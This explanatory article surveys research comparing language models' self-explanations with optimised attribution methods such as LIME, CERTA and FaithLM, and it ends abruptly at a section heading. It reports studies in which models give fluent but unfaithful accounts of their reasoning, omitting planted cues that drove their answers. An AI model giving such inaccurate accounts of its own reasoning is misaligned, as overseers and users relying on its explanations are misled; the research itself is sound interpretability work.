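# Faithfulness of language model self-explanations compared with optimised explanation methods

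## What are self-explanations and optimised explanations, and when is one faithful?

A large language model answers a question by generating text, and if a user then asks why it gave that answer, it generates more text. A *self-explanation* is an explanation that a model writes for its own answer in this way, without any search or scoring. An *optimised explanation* is one that a procedure chooses, fits or trains to do well on some measure of how the model behaves. Comparisons between the two mostly concern *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the answer. Some papers call this fidelity.

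*FaithLM* (2024), which introduced a method of the same name for optimising written explanations, includes an example from ECQA, a collection of commonsense questions with explanations by human annotators. The question is: "Where would you put coins if you want to bring them with you?" The options are medium, water fountain, wishing well, desk and purse. A language model wrongly answered "desk", and a second language model was asked to explain that answer. It said, roughly, that desks often have drawers or containers where coins could sit for a while, but a purse is the most practical choice for carrying them.

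The *target model* is the model whose answer needs explaining, and the *explainer* is the model or algorithm that produces the explanation. In a self-explanation, the same model is both. The paper used two different models, Claude-2 and Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model), but its caption and main text differ on which was which.

### Three forms of self-explanation

The simplest form is answer, then explain. The model outputs "desk" and the user asks for the reason. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes this order as

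$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

where $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ the answer and $z$ the explanation. The answer depends on the question alone; the explanation depends on both. A prompt can also ask for the explanation first, so that the model draws $z$ from $p(z \mid x)$ and then answers with its own explanation in view, from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$.

*Chain of thought*, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, has the same formula as explain-then-answer but a different purpose. Researchers introduced it to get more right answers on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. Its use as an explanation was a by-product, but is now common. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on the technique and found that about 21.7% based a method or a safety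 argument on the assumption that the written steps reflect the model's computation.

A self-explanation can be a list of scores as well as prose. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to give every word of a film review an importance score between −1 and 1, in some runs before it judged the review and in others after. These scores are a self-explanation because the model wrote them itself.

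If the answer comes first, the explanation cannot have contributed to it, so an accurate explanation has to be a reconstruction. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the same weights produce both texts, so the model could in principle access or simulate its own earlier behaviour, although they cite earlier work that found models poor at this. They add that a model without self-knowledge could still produce explanations that fit its answers if it imitated people well enough both when answering and when explaining. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more sceptical. They think a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, with no information about how it arrived at the answer, so genuine introspection is unlikely.

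If the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer, but it doesn't have to. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out √144 and still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its written reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation can change how accurately a model answers, so a user who asks for reasons first may get an explanation of a different answer from the one the model would otherwise have given.

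### What an optimised explanation optimises

Optimised explanations differ in what the procedure adjusts. Some procedures adjust a set of scores for the input words. An explanation that scores parts of the input is called a *feature attribution*. LIME, the best-known method of this type, removes many combinations of words from the input and fits a simple linear model to the target model's responses. The fitted coefficients are the scores. For the coins question, LIME might give "put" a high score and "bring" a low one.

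The procedure may instead adjust the wording of a text explanation. FaithLM gives the explainer its earlier explanations and their scores on a faithfulness test, then prompts it to write one that scores higher.

The last possibility is to adjust the weights of the explaining model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran many experiments in which they edited a prompt and recorded whether the target model's behaviour changed. They then trained target models to predict the outcomes of such edits to their own prompts and, in a separate experiment, to write explanations. Such a model explains itself in a single pass, and its output looks like a self-explanation. The explanation still counts as optimised because training fitted the model to measurements of behaviour.

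The distinction between self-explanations and optimised explanations is a little blurry. Developers train ordinary chat models to give coherent and helpful responses, so a plain self-explanation is also a product of optimisation. But that training optimises for what people like to read rather than for an accurate account of what drove the answer.

Some methods that papers use for comparison don't involve optimisation. Occlusion removes each word in turn and records how much the model's output changes. Relevance propagation takes the model's score for its answer and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the input words. Both apply a fixed rule and don't adjust the result to do better on a test. Their explanations are *computed* rather than optimised, so a self-explanation that beats occlusion has not thereby beaten an optimised explanation.

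The optimiser's objective also matters. LIME fits its linear model to the target model's responses, and researchers then usually evaluate the resulting explanation scores with separate tests. FaithLM optimises the same score that is later reported as faithfulness, so a rise in that score shows that the search works. Whether the explanation is any closer to the cause of "desk" depends on how well the score measures faithfulness.

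### Faithful, plausible, relevant, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work relies on. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of the reasons, may act on that account.

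*Relevance* and *factual correctness* are distinct from these properties. An explanation is relevant if it is about the question asked and the answer given. It is factually correct if its statements about the world are true. Madsen and colleagues note that most work on "hallucination" in language models concerns factual correctness, not faithfulness.

The coins question can illustrate all four if we invent a cause. Suppose the target model tends to treat the fourth option as correct, and answered "desk" because "desk" was listed fourth.

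| Explanation of "desk" | Faithful | Plausible | Relevant | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Desk" was the fourth option. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Desks have drawers, and people keep coins in drawers. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Desk" was fourth, and the fourth option is always right. | yes | no | yes | no |
| A purse is made for carrying coins. | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mints strike coins from metal. | no | no | no | yes |

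The explanation about drawers is the dangerous one because every statement in it is true and it supports the model's answer, yet it has nothing to do with why the model gave that answer. The true cause looks almost off-topic, since a position in a list has no connection with coins. A reader who discards explanations for not discussing the subject matter would throw out the only faithful ones in the table. The line about the purse is close to the second half of FaithLM's real explanation, which first accounts for "desk" and then recommends something else.

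The third row contains a falsehood but still counts as faithful. A wrong answer often has a wrong reason, and an accurate report of that reason will repeat the mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues say explicitly that an incorrect prediction can have a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues are less clear. They list four criteria for a faithful chain of thought: the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the steps leave out no critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. They call the four jointly necessary, but concede that soundness is not a strict requirement because a model can reason badly. Soundness should not be required of explanations for wrong answers.

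People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject judging faithfulness against human-written reference answers and explanations. An annotator's explanation for the coins question would argue for "purse", and an explainer that came close to it would describe how a sensible person thinks about coins.

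Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was unfaithful.

### Why every test is a proxy

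Nobody can look up the true cause of "desk". A model's developer has all its weights, but these are numbers, and the computation from question to answer runs through many components in parallel. Researchers can sometimes trace part of it. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the features the model used calculate the sum, while others act like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The model's own explanation was that it added the digits and carried the one. This is about as clear a view of an unfaithful self-explanation as anyone has obtained, and it took laborious analysis of one small sum.

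Karvonen and colleagues note that the true causes are usually unknown and can't be checked directly. Researchers instead use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour and test the prediction. For example, if position caused the answer "desk", moving "desk" to second place should make the model stop choosing it. If the reason was that desks have drawers, the model should answer differently when the question describes a desk without them.

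Each such test leans on an assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three that the field relied on, without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's own is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If "change" in place of "coins" still yields "desk", the explanation should stay the same too.
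- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the words that an explanation marks as important should then change the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three break down for large language models. The same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A missing comma can change a prediction. A model may also keep answering from stored knowledge after the important words are removed. For example, if "coins" is removed from the question, "bring them with you" may still be enough for the model to pick an option. Many tests also introduce error by using another language model to contradict, classify or score the explanation. The tests still have some value, but a score measures faithfulness only as far as the test's assumption holds. Sun found that models optimised to do well on one test of chain-of-thought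 faithfulness did not consistently improve on others.

Any explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will depart from that reasoning in some cases. Nearly every explanation would therefore fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

### The cue that went unmentioned

One way round the missing ground truth is to give the model's answer a known cause. Turpin and colleagues did this with real models in 2023, in an experiment much like the made-up story about "desk". It became the standard demonstration that fluent reasoning can be unfaithful. As Barez and colleagues recount it, Turpin's team arranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer always appeared under the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy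 fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the ordering, and when the models were wrong they gave detailed reasoning for the wrong answer.

Later models mention planted cues more often, but the rates vary widely. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study they cite, the rate was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same training in long reasoning. The difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures suggests that the rate depends on the set-up as much as on the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases.

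Less obvious cues still tend to go unreported. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models a user's preferences, either in a plain summary or in raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer them. They checked whether the reasoning included a statement that the model was tailoring its answer, a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue. For all 15 models, the reasoning included that statement less often when the preferences were only implied.

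Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an omission does not necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. A short text cannot report everything a large network does, so a missing hint may only show that the explanation is incomplete. They drew many samples per question and found that, when the hint was a professor's opinion, one small Gemma model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Two Llama models stayed below 50%, and the models rarely mentioned hints hidden in metadata or visual markers, however many samples were drawn. The defence therefore works best for one model and one kind of hint, and it relies on repeated sampling, whereas a user normally reads only one explanation.

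Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, passed other kinds of test, and some carried part of the hint's influence to the answer without naming it. An explanation can evidently help produce an answer and still leave out what started the reasoning. If it leaves out one influence among several, "incomplete" seems a fair word. But an explanation that gives drawers as the cause when the real cause was fourth place is false, and adding detail about drawers would not correct it.

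## Do self-explanations pick out the important words as well as attribution methods do?

A list of important words is easier to test than a prose explanation, which often makes no clear prediction. If a model names "superb" as the word that decided its verdict on a film review, researchers can delete "superb" and see whether the verdict changes. They can do the same with the words that an attribution method ranks highest. In early comparisons of this kind, mostly on film reviews, self-explanations and attribution methods performed about equally well. In a larger comparison from 2026, on database records, the attribution methods performed clearly better.

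### How occlusion, LIME and relevance propagation score words

Take the three-word review "Slow, funny, charming" and suppose that a model gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. Suppose also that we can query the model on every selection of the words, with these (invented) results:

| Words left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| slow, funny, charming | 0.90 |
| funny, charming | 0.95 |
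| slow, charming | 0.85 |
| slow, funny | 0.80 |
| charming | 0.95 |
| funny | 0.90 |
| slow | 0.10 |
| none | 0.50 |

*Occlusion*, which removes one word at a time, scores each word by the drop in probability:

$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the full text and $f(x_{-w})$ is its output without the word $w$. "Charming" scores 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, "funny" scores 0.05 and "slow" scores −0.05. "Charming" and "funny" score low even though together they decide the answer, because when either one is removed, the other keeps the probability high.

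*LIME* gets round this because it removes several words at once. The linear model that it fits to the responses has the form

$$g(z) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the squared difference between $g$ and the model's outputs, usually with more weight on selections close to the full text. With all eight selections above and equal weights, each coefficient $c_i$, and so each word's score, is simply the average output with the word present minus the average with it absent. That gives 0.34 for "charming", 0.29 for "funny" and −0.16 for "slow". A close relative called SHAP also removes many combinations of words, but divides the credit by a rule from game theory.

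*Layer-wise relevance propagation* needs no deletions, but it does need the model's weights. It treats the network's score for its answer as a stock of "relevance", which each unit passes back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the layer above. If a unit with relevance 2.0 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. A word's score is the total relevance that finally arrives at the numbers representing it. Language models need some extra rules, because their attention layers multiply activations together instead of only adding them up.

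### How the tests score a list of words

Two of the usual measures are mirror images. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's output when the top $k$ words go, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only those words stay:

$$\text{comp}_k = f(x) - f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{suff}_k = f(x) - f(x_{k})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers often average these scores over several values of $k$, so the order of the words matters as well as which words are chosen. A *decision flip* is a cruder measure based on whether the answer changes. One version removes only the top word. Another removes words in order of importance until the answer changes, and records the fraction removed.

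Here is how two explanations of the invented review would do if each named two words:

| Words named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Does removing both flip the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny, charming | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 | yes |
| slow, charming | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | no |

The two explanations differ clearly in comprehensiveness but only slightly in sufficiency. The single-word flip test can't distinguish between any explanations of this review, because deleting any one word leaves the probability at 0.5 or higher.

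### ChatGPT on 100 film reviews

In 2023 Huang and colleagues used these tests to compare ChatGPT's word scores with those from occlusion and LIME, on 100 sentences from a standard collection of film reviews. They had no access to the model's probabilities, so they used the confidence between 0 and 1 that ChatGPT wrote next to its verdict. They also ran occlusion and LIME under the same prompt as the self-explanation, because they considered a model with a different prompt to be in effect a different model.

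| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation first* | | | |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Flips after removing the top word (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Fraction removed before a flip (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| *Answer first* | | | |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
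| Sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flips after removing the top word | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Fraction removed before a flip | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, which seems right because most of the gaps are tiny. The difference between 0.18 and 0.13, for example, is five reviews out of 100. Occlusion's lead on single-word flips also means little, because occlusion tries deleting each word and picks the one whose deletion has the largest effect.

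LIME has a slight edge, though. It had the best sufficiency in both halves of the table and was best or joint best on the fraction removed. In a further experiment, the prompt asked ChatGPT only for the most important fifth of the words, without scores. Removing the words it named lowered its confidence by 0.10 or 0.11, depending on whether the explanation or the answer came first. Removing the same number of LIME's top words lowered it by 0.17 or 0.18.

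LIME achieved this with far fewer queries than usual. The standard software queries the model 5,000 times per explanation, but Huang and colleagues used ten queries per token (a word or piece of a word), or 183 on average. Each explanation still took about 20 minutes. The self-explanation came with the answer and needed no extra queries, so they suggested it as a substitute that takes less computation.

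Asking ChatGPT for word scores made its verdicts less accurate. It classified 92% of the reviews correctly when it gave only a verdict, 88% when it added word scores afterwards, and 85% when it gave the scores first. Huang and colleagues think a model does worse when it has to reason from word scores because the verdict on a review doesn't reduce to a score for each word. A user who runs LIME on the verdict-only prompt avoids this loss but has to query the model many times.

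### Why the tie is hard to interpret

The three methods scored about the same but mostly disagreed about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may not have distinguished good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may have been mediocre and some other explanation would have scored much higher.

There is strong evidence that the test is insensitive. ChatGPT's confidences were round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, and they barely changed when words were removed. For a review that called its film "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", ChatGPT's confidence was 0.90. It was still 0.80 after "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" were removed, although the remaining text, "One of the, movies", contains no praise. Under the explanation-first prompt, 82.6% of words had an occlusion score of exactly zero.

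The clearest sign of trouble comes from a fifth measure, which correlates a method's word scores with the effect of deleting each word. Occlusion scores are those effects, so occlusion should get a perfect 1.0. It got 0.00 in one set-up and −0.02 in the other, because so many words tied at zero and the software broke ties at random. The measure is therefore no use for ranking the other methods.

The self-explanations also gave many words the same score. Reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 distinct scores per review when it explained first and 5.69 when it answered first. Much of the removal order therefore came from random tie-breaking. When the researchers put example scores in the prompt to encourage finer distinctions, ChatGPT tended to copy them. If "the" had a score of 0.163 in an example, it often got 0.163 in the new review.

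Explanations may also disagree because some words in the text are redundant, in which case neither explanation is wrong. In the invented review, one explanation might name "funny" and another "charming". They would disagree completely but score almost the same.

Interpreting a tie requires knowing how a bad explanation and an excellent one would score on the same texts. A random ordering of the words gives the lower score, and a search over word selections can approximate the upper one. (Typical reviews are too long for an exhaustive search, since 18 words have 262,144 possible selections.) If random orderings also score 0.17, we can't learn anything about self-explanations from a tie at 0.17. If random orderings score 0.02 and the best selection scores 0.60, the tied methods do better than chance but fall far short of what is possible. Huang and colleagues compared their three methods only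 with each other, so their results don't show which of these is the case.

Madsen and colleagues instead dropped the confidence numbers and let the model answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The model first lists the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A program then replaces those words with a redaction marker, and the model classifies the result in a new chat, where it cannot see its earlier answer. If it can still classify the text, the explanation fails. In a variant, the model redacts the words itself.

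The experiments covered Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four tasks, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. Results varied widely. The largest Llama 2 model named words that passed the check on simple synthetic questions and on judging whether one text follows from another, but not on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a tenth of its size, was much better than every other model at naming important words in film reviews. Rewording the prompt made little difference to the large Llama 2 model, so the wording did not cause its failures.

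This check avoids the rounding problem, but it can count a decision flip as a failure. If "funny" and "charming" are redacted from the invented review, the model will confidently call the remainder negative, which fails the check because the model can still classify the text. A model could also pass by listing every word as important. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this about redactions but did not see it happen. They tested no attribution methods, so their results show that self-explanations are unreliable, but not that LIME would have done better.

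### Do models know which words they used, or which words people would use?

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested self-explanations against layer-wise relevance propagation. Four models classified the sentiment of texts in English, Danish and Italian, and looked for signs of forced labour in another set of texts. The words the models chose matched human annotations better than those chosen by relevance propagation, and the two methods were about equally faithful.

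In a later version of the paper, which uses models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, self-explanations do better than relevance propagation. Removing the words that a model had named produced a steeper early drop than removing the words with the most relevance, which tended to be tokens that give the text its structure. However, the removal test needs an order, and a self-explanation of this type is an unordered set of words. Brandl and Eberle ordered the words by a greedy search on the model, which at each step looks for the word with the greatest effect. They did not use this search for relevance propagation. The steep early drop therefore reflects both the model's choice of words and an order optimised using the target model's responses. A fairer comparison would remove the whole set at once, or use the same search for both methods.

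A model may not need any self-knowledge to score well. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared self-explanations with words that human annotators had marked and with three methods based on the network's gradients and attention weights. Three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters sorted 200 food-recall notices by type of hazard and 200 film-review excerpts by sentiment. Each model then named the phrases that had most influenced it. The researchers masked the text in steps of 20%, starting with the most important words in one run and the least important in another.

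On the food recalls, the words chosen by the models and by human annotators were among the most faithful explanations. The annotators knew nothing about Gemma or Llama, but they did well because both they and the models associate "salmonella" with biological hazards. Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations score well because they mimic human assessment. They found no advantage in faithfulness for the gradient and attention methods.

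In the masking test, Gemma 2B classified every fully masked notice as "biological", so the 30% of notices it had already put in that class ended up with the same label however much text was masked. The test may also have put the gradient and attention methods at an unfair disadvantage, because they often give high scores to punctuation, which a network may need to parse a sentence even if it doesn't help distinguish one hazard from another. Randl and colleagues therefore caution that a better masking score for self-explanations doesn't necessarily mean greater faithfulness.

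In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to three tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Again, the extracted words largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully reflect the model's decision process. Randl and colleagues describe such an explanation as the model's "guess", based on its training data.

If that is right, a self-explanation should do well when the model relies on the same words a sensible person would, and badly when it doesn't. Film reviews are about the most favourable case, because almost everyone knows that "superb" is praise and a competent model's verdict will usually depend on that word. A tie on film reviews is therefore weak evidence about cases like the earlier one, where the answer "desk" depended on its place in the list.

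### Database records: a clear win for attribution

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, chose a task where the important words are less obvious. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, one record might list a Nikon D850 with a full-frame sensor and the other might list a Nikon D750 with a similar sensor. The researchers tested three models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B) on ten datasets, mostly of products. They told the models what kind of explanation to give but not how to work it out.

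They compared the self-explanations with two attribution methods designed for the task. Lemon is a version of LIME for pairs of records. CERTA finds a third record that flips the model's verdict when it replaces one of the pair. It then copies values from this record into the original, a few at a time, until the verdict flips, and repeats this with many other records. A field or word gets a high score if it was changed in a large share of the flips.

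To test an explanation, the researchers removed the top 10% of its words, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plotted the model's F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) at each step. The area under that curve is the result. A smaller area is better, since accuracy should collapse early if the explanation has found the right words. These are the averages over the ten datasets for scores on individual words:

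| Method | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, plain prompt | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Self-explanation, ten examples in the prompt | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Lemon | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Every comparison between a self-explanation and an attribution method was statistically significant. CERTA's margin should be discounted somewhat, because CERTA builds its scores from edits that flip the answer and the test measures something very similar. Lemon's margin is harder to explain away. Lemon differs from LIME only in details, and LIME was only nearly tied with ChatGPT in 2023.

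The two studies differ in several ways, so the cause of their different outcomes isn't certain. The test on records didn't depend on confidence numbers that the model made up, and it used many more examples. The task probably matters too. It is easy to guess which words in a film review carry the sentiment, but harder to guess whether a model matched two cameras on the model number, the sensor or the resolution. ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023, and their self-explanations still lost clearly to Lemon, so weaker models can't be the reason.

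The self-explanations were also unstable. Claude's rankings of fields under different prompts had an average rank correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, compared with about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. When Teofili and colleagues asked for scores on whole fields and separately for scores on single words, the two sets of scores were almost unrelated, so at most one of them can be an accurate account of the same decision.

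More worryingly, Claude's self-explanations under the plain prompt were much less faithful when its verdict was wrong than when it was right, by 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten examples in the prompt, the gap shrank to 0.09. The attribution methods were about as faithful for wrong verdicts as for right ones. This fits the view that models' self-explanations reflect what a sensible person would have relied on, since a model that reaches a wrong verdict has probably relied on something else.

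The self-explanations could still help an attribution method. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid called Ellmer that collects the words a model names under three different prompts, keeps the most frequent ones, and runs the attribution method on those alone. When scoring single words, it starts with five and adds more if those account for too little of the total score. Ellmer with CERTA scored 0.05 or 0.06 on the test in the table, close to CERTA's own result, and reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten. Since such a short list was usually enough, the models must have been fairly good at naming candidates, and their mistakes were largely in ranking them.

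### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also explain an answer by rewriting the input so that its answer would change. Such a *counterfactual* edit is easy to check by giving the model the edited text in a new chat and seeing whether the answer changes. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a senior software job. When asked for an edit of at most five words that would lead it to accept, it changed the candidate's degree from biology to computer science. Given the edited résumé in a new chat, it accepted the candidate.

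Success depends heavily on the task. Madsen and colleagues found that edits by Llama 2 and Mistral worked consistently only on film reviews, and those by Falcon never worked well. Randl and colleagues had similar results:

| Share of edits that changed the model's answer | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.94 |

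In the food recall failures, the models found the right word but made the wrong edit. Llama 3 replaced "salmonella" with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the Gemma models often just put "salmonella" in bold. A prompt that named the target class might have fixed much of this. Newer models still fall short on a different task. In Teofili and colleagues' tests on database records, between 62% and 78% of the self-explanations' word-level edits changed the prediction. CERTA's edits always did, but CERTA keeps editing until the prediction changes, so its perfect score shows only that its search finished.

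An edit can change a model's answer and still explain very little about that model. For example, replacing "superb" with "terrible" in a film review would change almost any classifier's verdict. Locating a model's decision boundary requires the smallest edit that changes its answer, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries (2025)* reports that models are bad at finding it. When they weren't asked for minimal edits, the models made edits that changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. When they were asked, they usually made edits too small to change it. Similarly, a model that approves loans for incomes above £35,000 might tell a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £100,000 would be enough, and then suggest £31,000 when pressed for the smallest change. The first figure is so far above the threshold that the applicant would learn little from it, and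 the second is wrong because the model would still refuse the loan.

To do better, a model would have to predict its own answer to the edited input before proposing the edit. The models in that study did not do this on their own, and instructing them to do it brought no significant improvement.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs (2026)* reports more encouraging results. Larger models changed their own predictions more reliably, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success rate, and their edits stayed close to the original in meaning. The two findings are compatible because replacing "superb" with "terrible" is a very small edit by most measures of textual similarity, yet it moves the review from one end of the scale to the other. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important (a correlation of 0.78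 with size). Larger models may therefore succeed more often because they are better at interpreting film reviews, without being any better at identifying what drives their own predictions.

Edits that simply fail can easily be replaced by trying again. Randl and colleagues (2025) sampled many candidate edits with increased randomness, checked each one on the model, and kept those that worked. They also gave a formula for the number of attempts needed. In the simplest case, where every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, at least one of $n$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance would take nine attempts at Llama 3's success rate of 0.29 on food recalls, and 26 at Gemma 2B's rate of 0.11. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that swaps one bacterium for another may do so every time. These figures are therefore probably too low.

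Even with the extra attempts, the procedure was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. It also turns a self-explanation into an optimised one, because the model writes all the candidates but the user sees only what is selected by a test of the model's behaviour.

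## How is a written explanation optimised, and how much does it gain over a self-explanation?

Deleting words from the input is a good way to test an explanation that is a list of those words, but prose explanations often rest on a claim that the input doesn't contain. *Large Language Models As Faithful Explainers* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the FaithLM paper, gives an example in which GPT-3.5 correctly answers "No" when asked whether water can boil at 10°C under normal atmospheric pressure. The explanation is that water boils at 100°C at that pressure. The question doesn't contain the number 100, so there is nothing to delete. Deleting "boil" might well change the answer, but only because the question would no longer make sense.

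FaithLM avoids this problem by contradicting the explanation instead of deleting anything. It then searches for an explanation whose contradiction changes the target model's answer.

### How FaithLM scores an explanation

The score takes three steps. First, an *evaluator agent* (a language model that plays a part in the test) receives the explanation and writes a sentence with the opposite meaning, the *contradicting statement*. For the boiling question, this would be a sentence denying that water boils at 100°C. Next, a program adds that sentence to the question as a hint, with a note that it "holds true". Finally, the target model answers the question again. In symbols, the score is

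$$S_E = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E)$$

where $X$ is the question, $E$ the explanation, $\neg E$ the contradicting statement and $f$ the target model's output. Many commercial models return only text, so the subtraction becomes a yes-or-no check. The score is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't. If "No" becomes "Yes" in the boiling example, the explanation scores 1. The *contradiction score* for a whole dataset is the share of explanations that score 1. (In the version of *FaithLM* published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, its name is the "contrary-hint score".)

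If an explanation states what the model relied on, denying it should change the answer. The answer can also change for other reasons, so the test is open to dispute, but a search can still maximise the score.

Chuang and colleagues define a flip as a change from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. On a question with two options, every change is a flip, but on a question with five, a target model can move from one wrong answer ("desk") to another ("wishing well") without flipping.

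### The first loop: rewriting one explanation

FaithLM has two separate search procedures. The first improves the explanation of a single answer:

1. The explainer receives the question, the target model's answer and a human-written prompt asking why the model gave that answer.
2. The evaluator agent writes a contradicting statement, the target model answers again, and a program records the score.
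3. The program adds the explanation and its score to a list of earlier attempts.
4. The explainer receives the list and writes a new explanation that is supposed to score higher.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the answer flips or 20 rounds have passed. A full run takes about 60 model calls (one each for the explanation, the contradiction and the new answer in every round), while a self-explanation takes one. The technique of showing a language model its past attempts with their scores comes from 2023 work by Yang and colleagues on language models as optimisers.

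Chuang and colleagues show a sample list of scored drafts for a question about apple trees, which the target model had answered with "farmland". A draft saying that apple trees are likely to be abundant in farmland scored 0, while one saying that they need open spaces and fertile soil, which farmland has, scored 1. The instructions with the list describe the score as a measure of how well the text relates to the question and answer as an explanation. They don't mention contradictions or flips, so the explainer has no obvious way to deliberately write for the test.

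The first loop also gives the explainer very little to learn from. Each score on a single question is 0 or 1, and the search stops at the first 1, so the explainer should only see drafts that scored 0. (The farmland list contains a success, so it is either a fixed demonstration or comes from a run that continued after a flip.) As described, this loop is close to asking for a different explanation up to 20 times and keeping the first one that passes.

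### The second loop: rewriting the prompt

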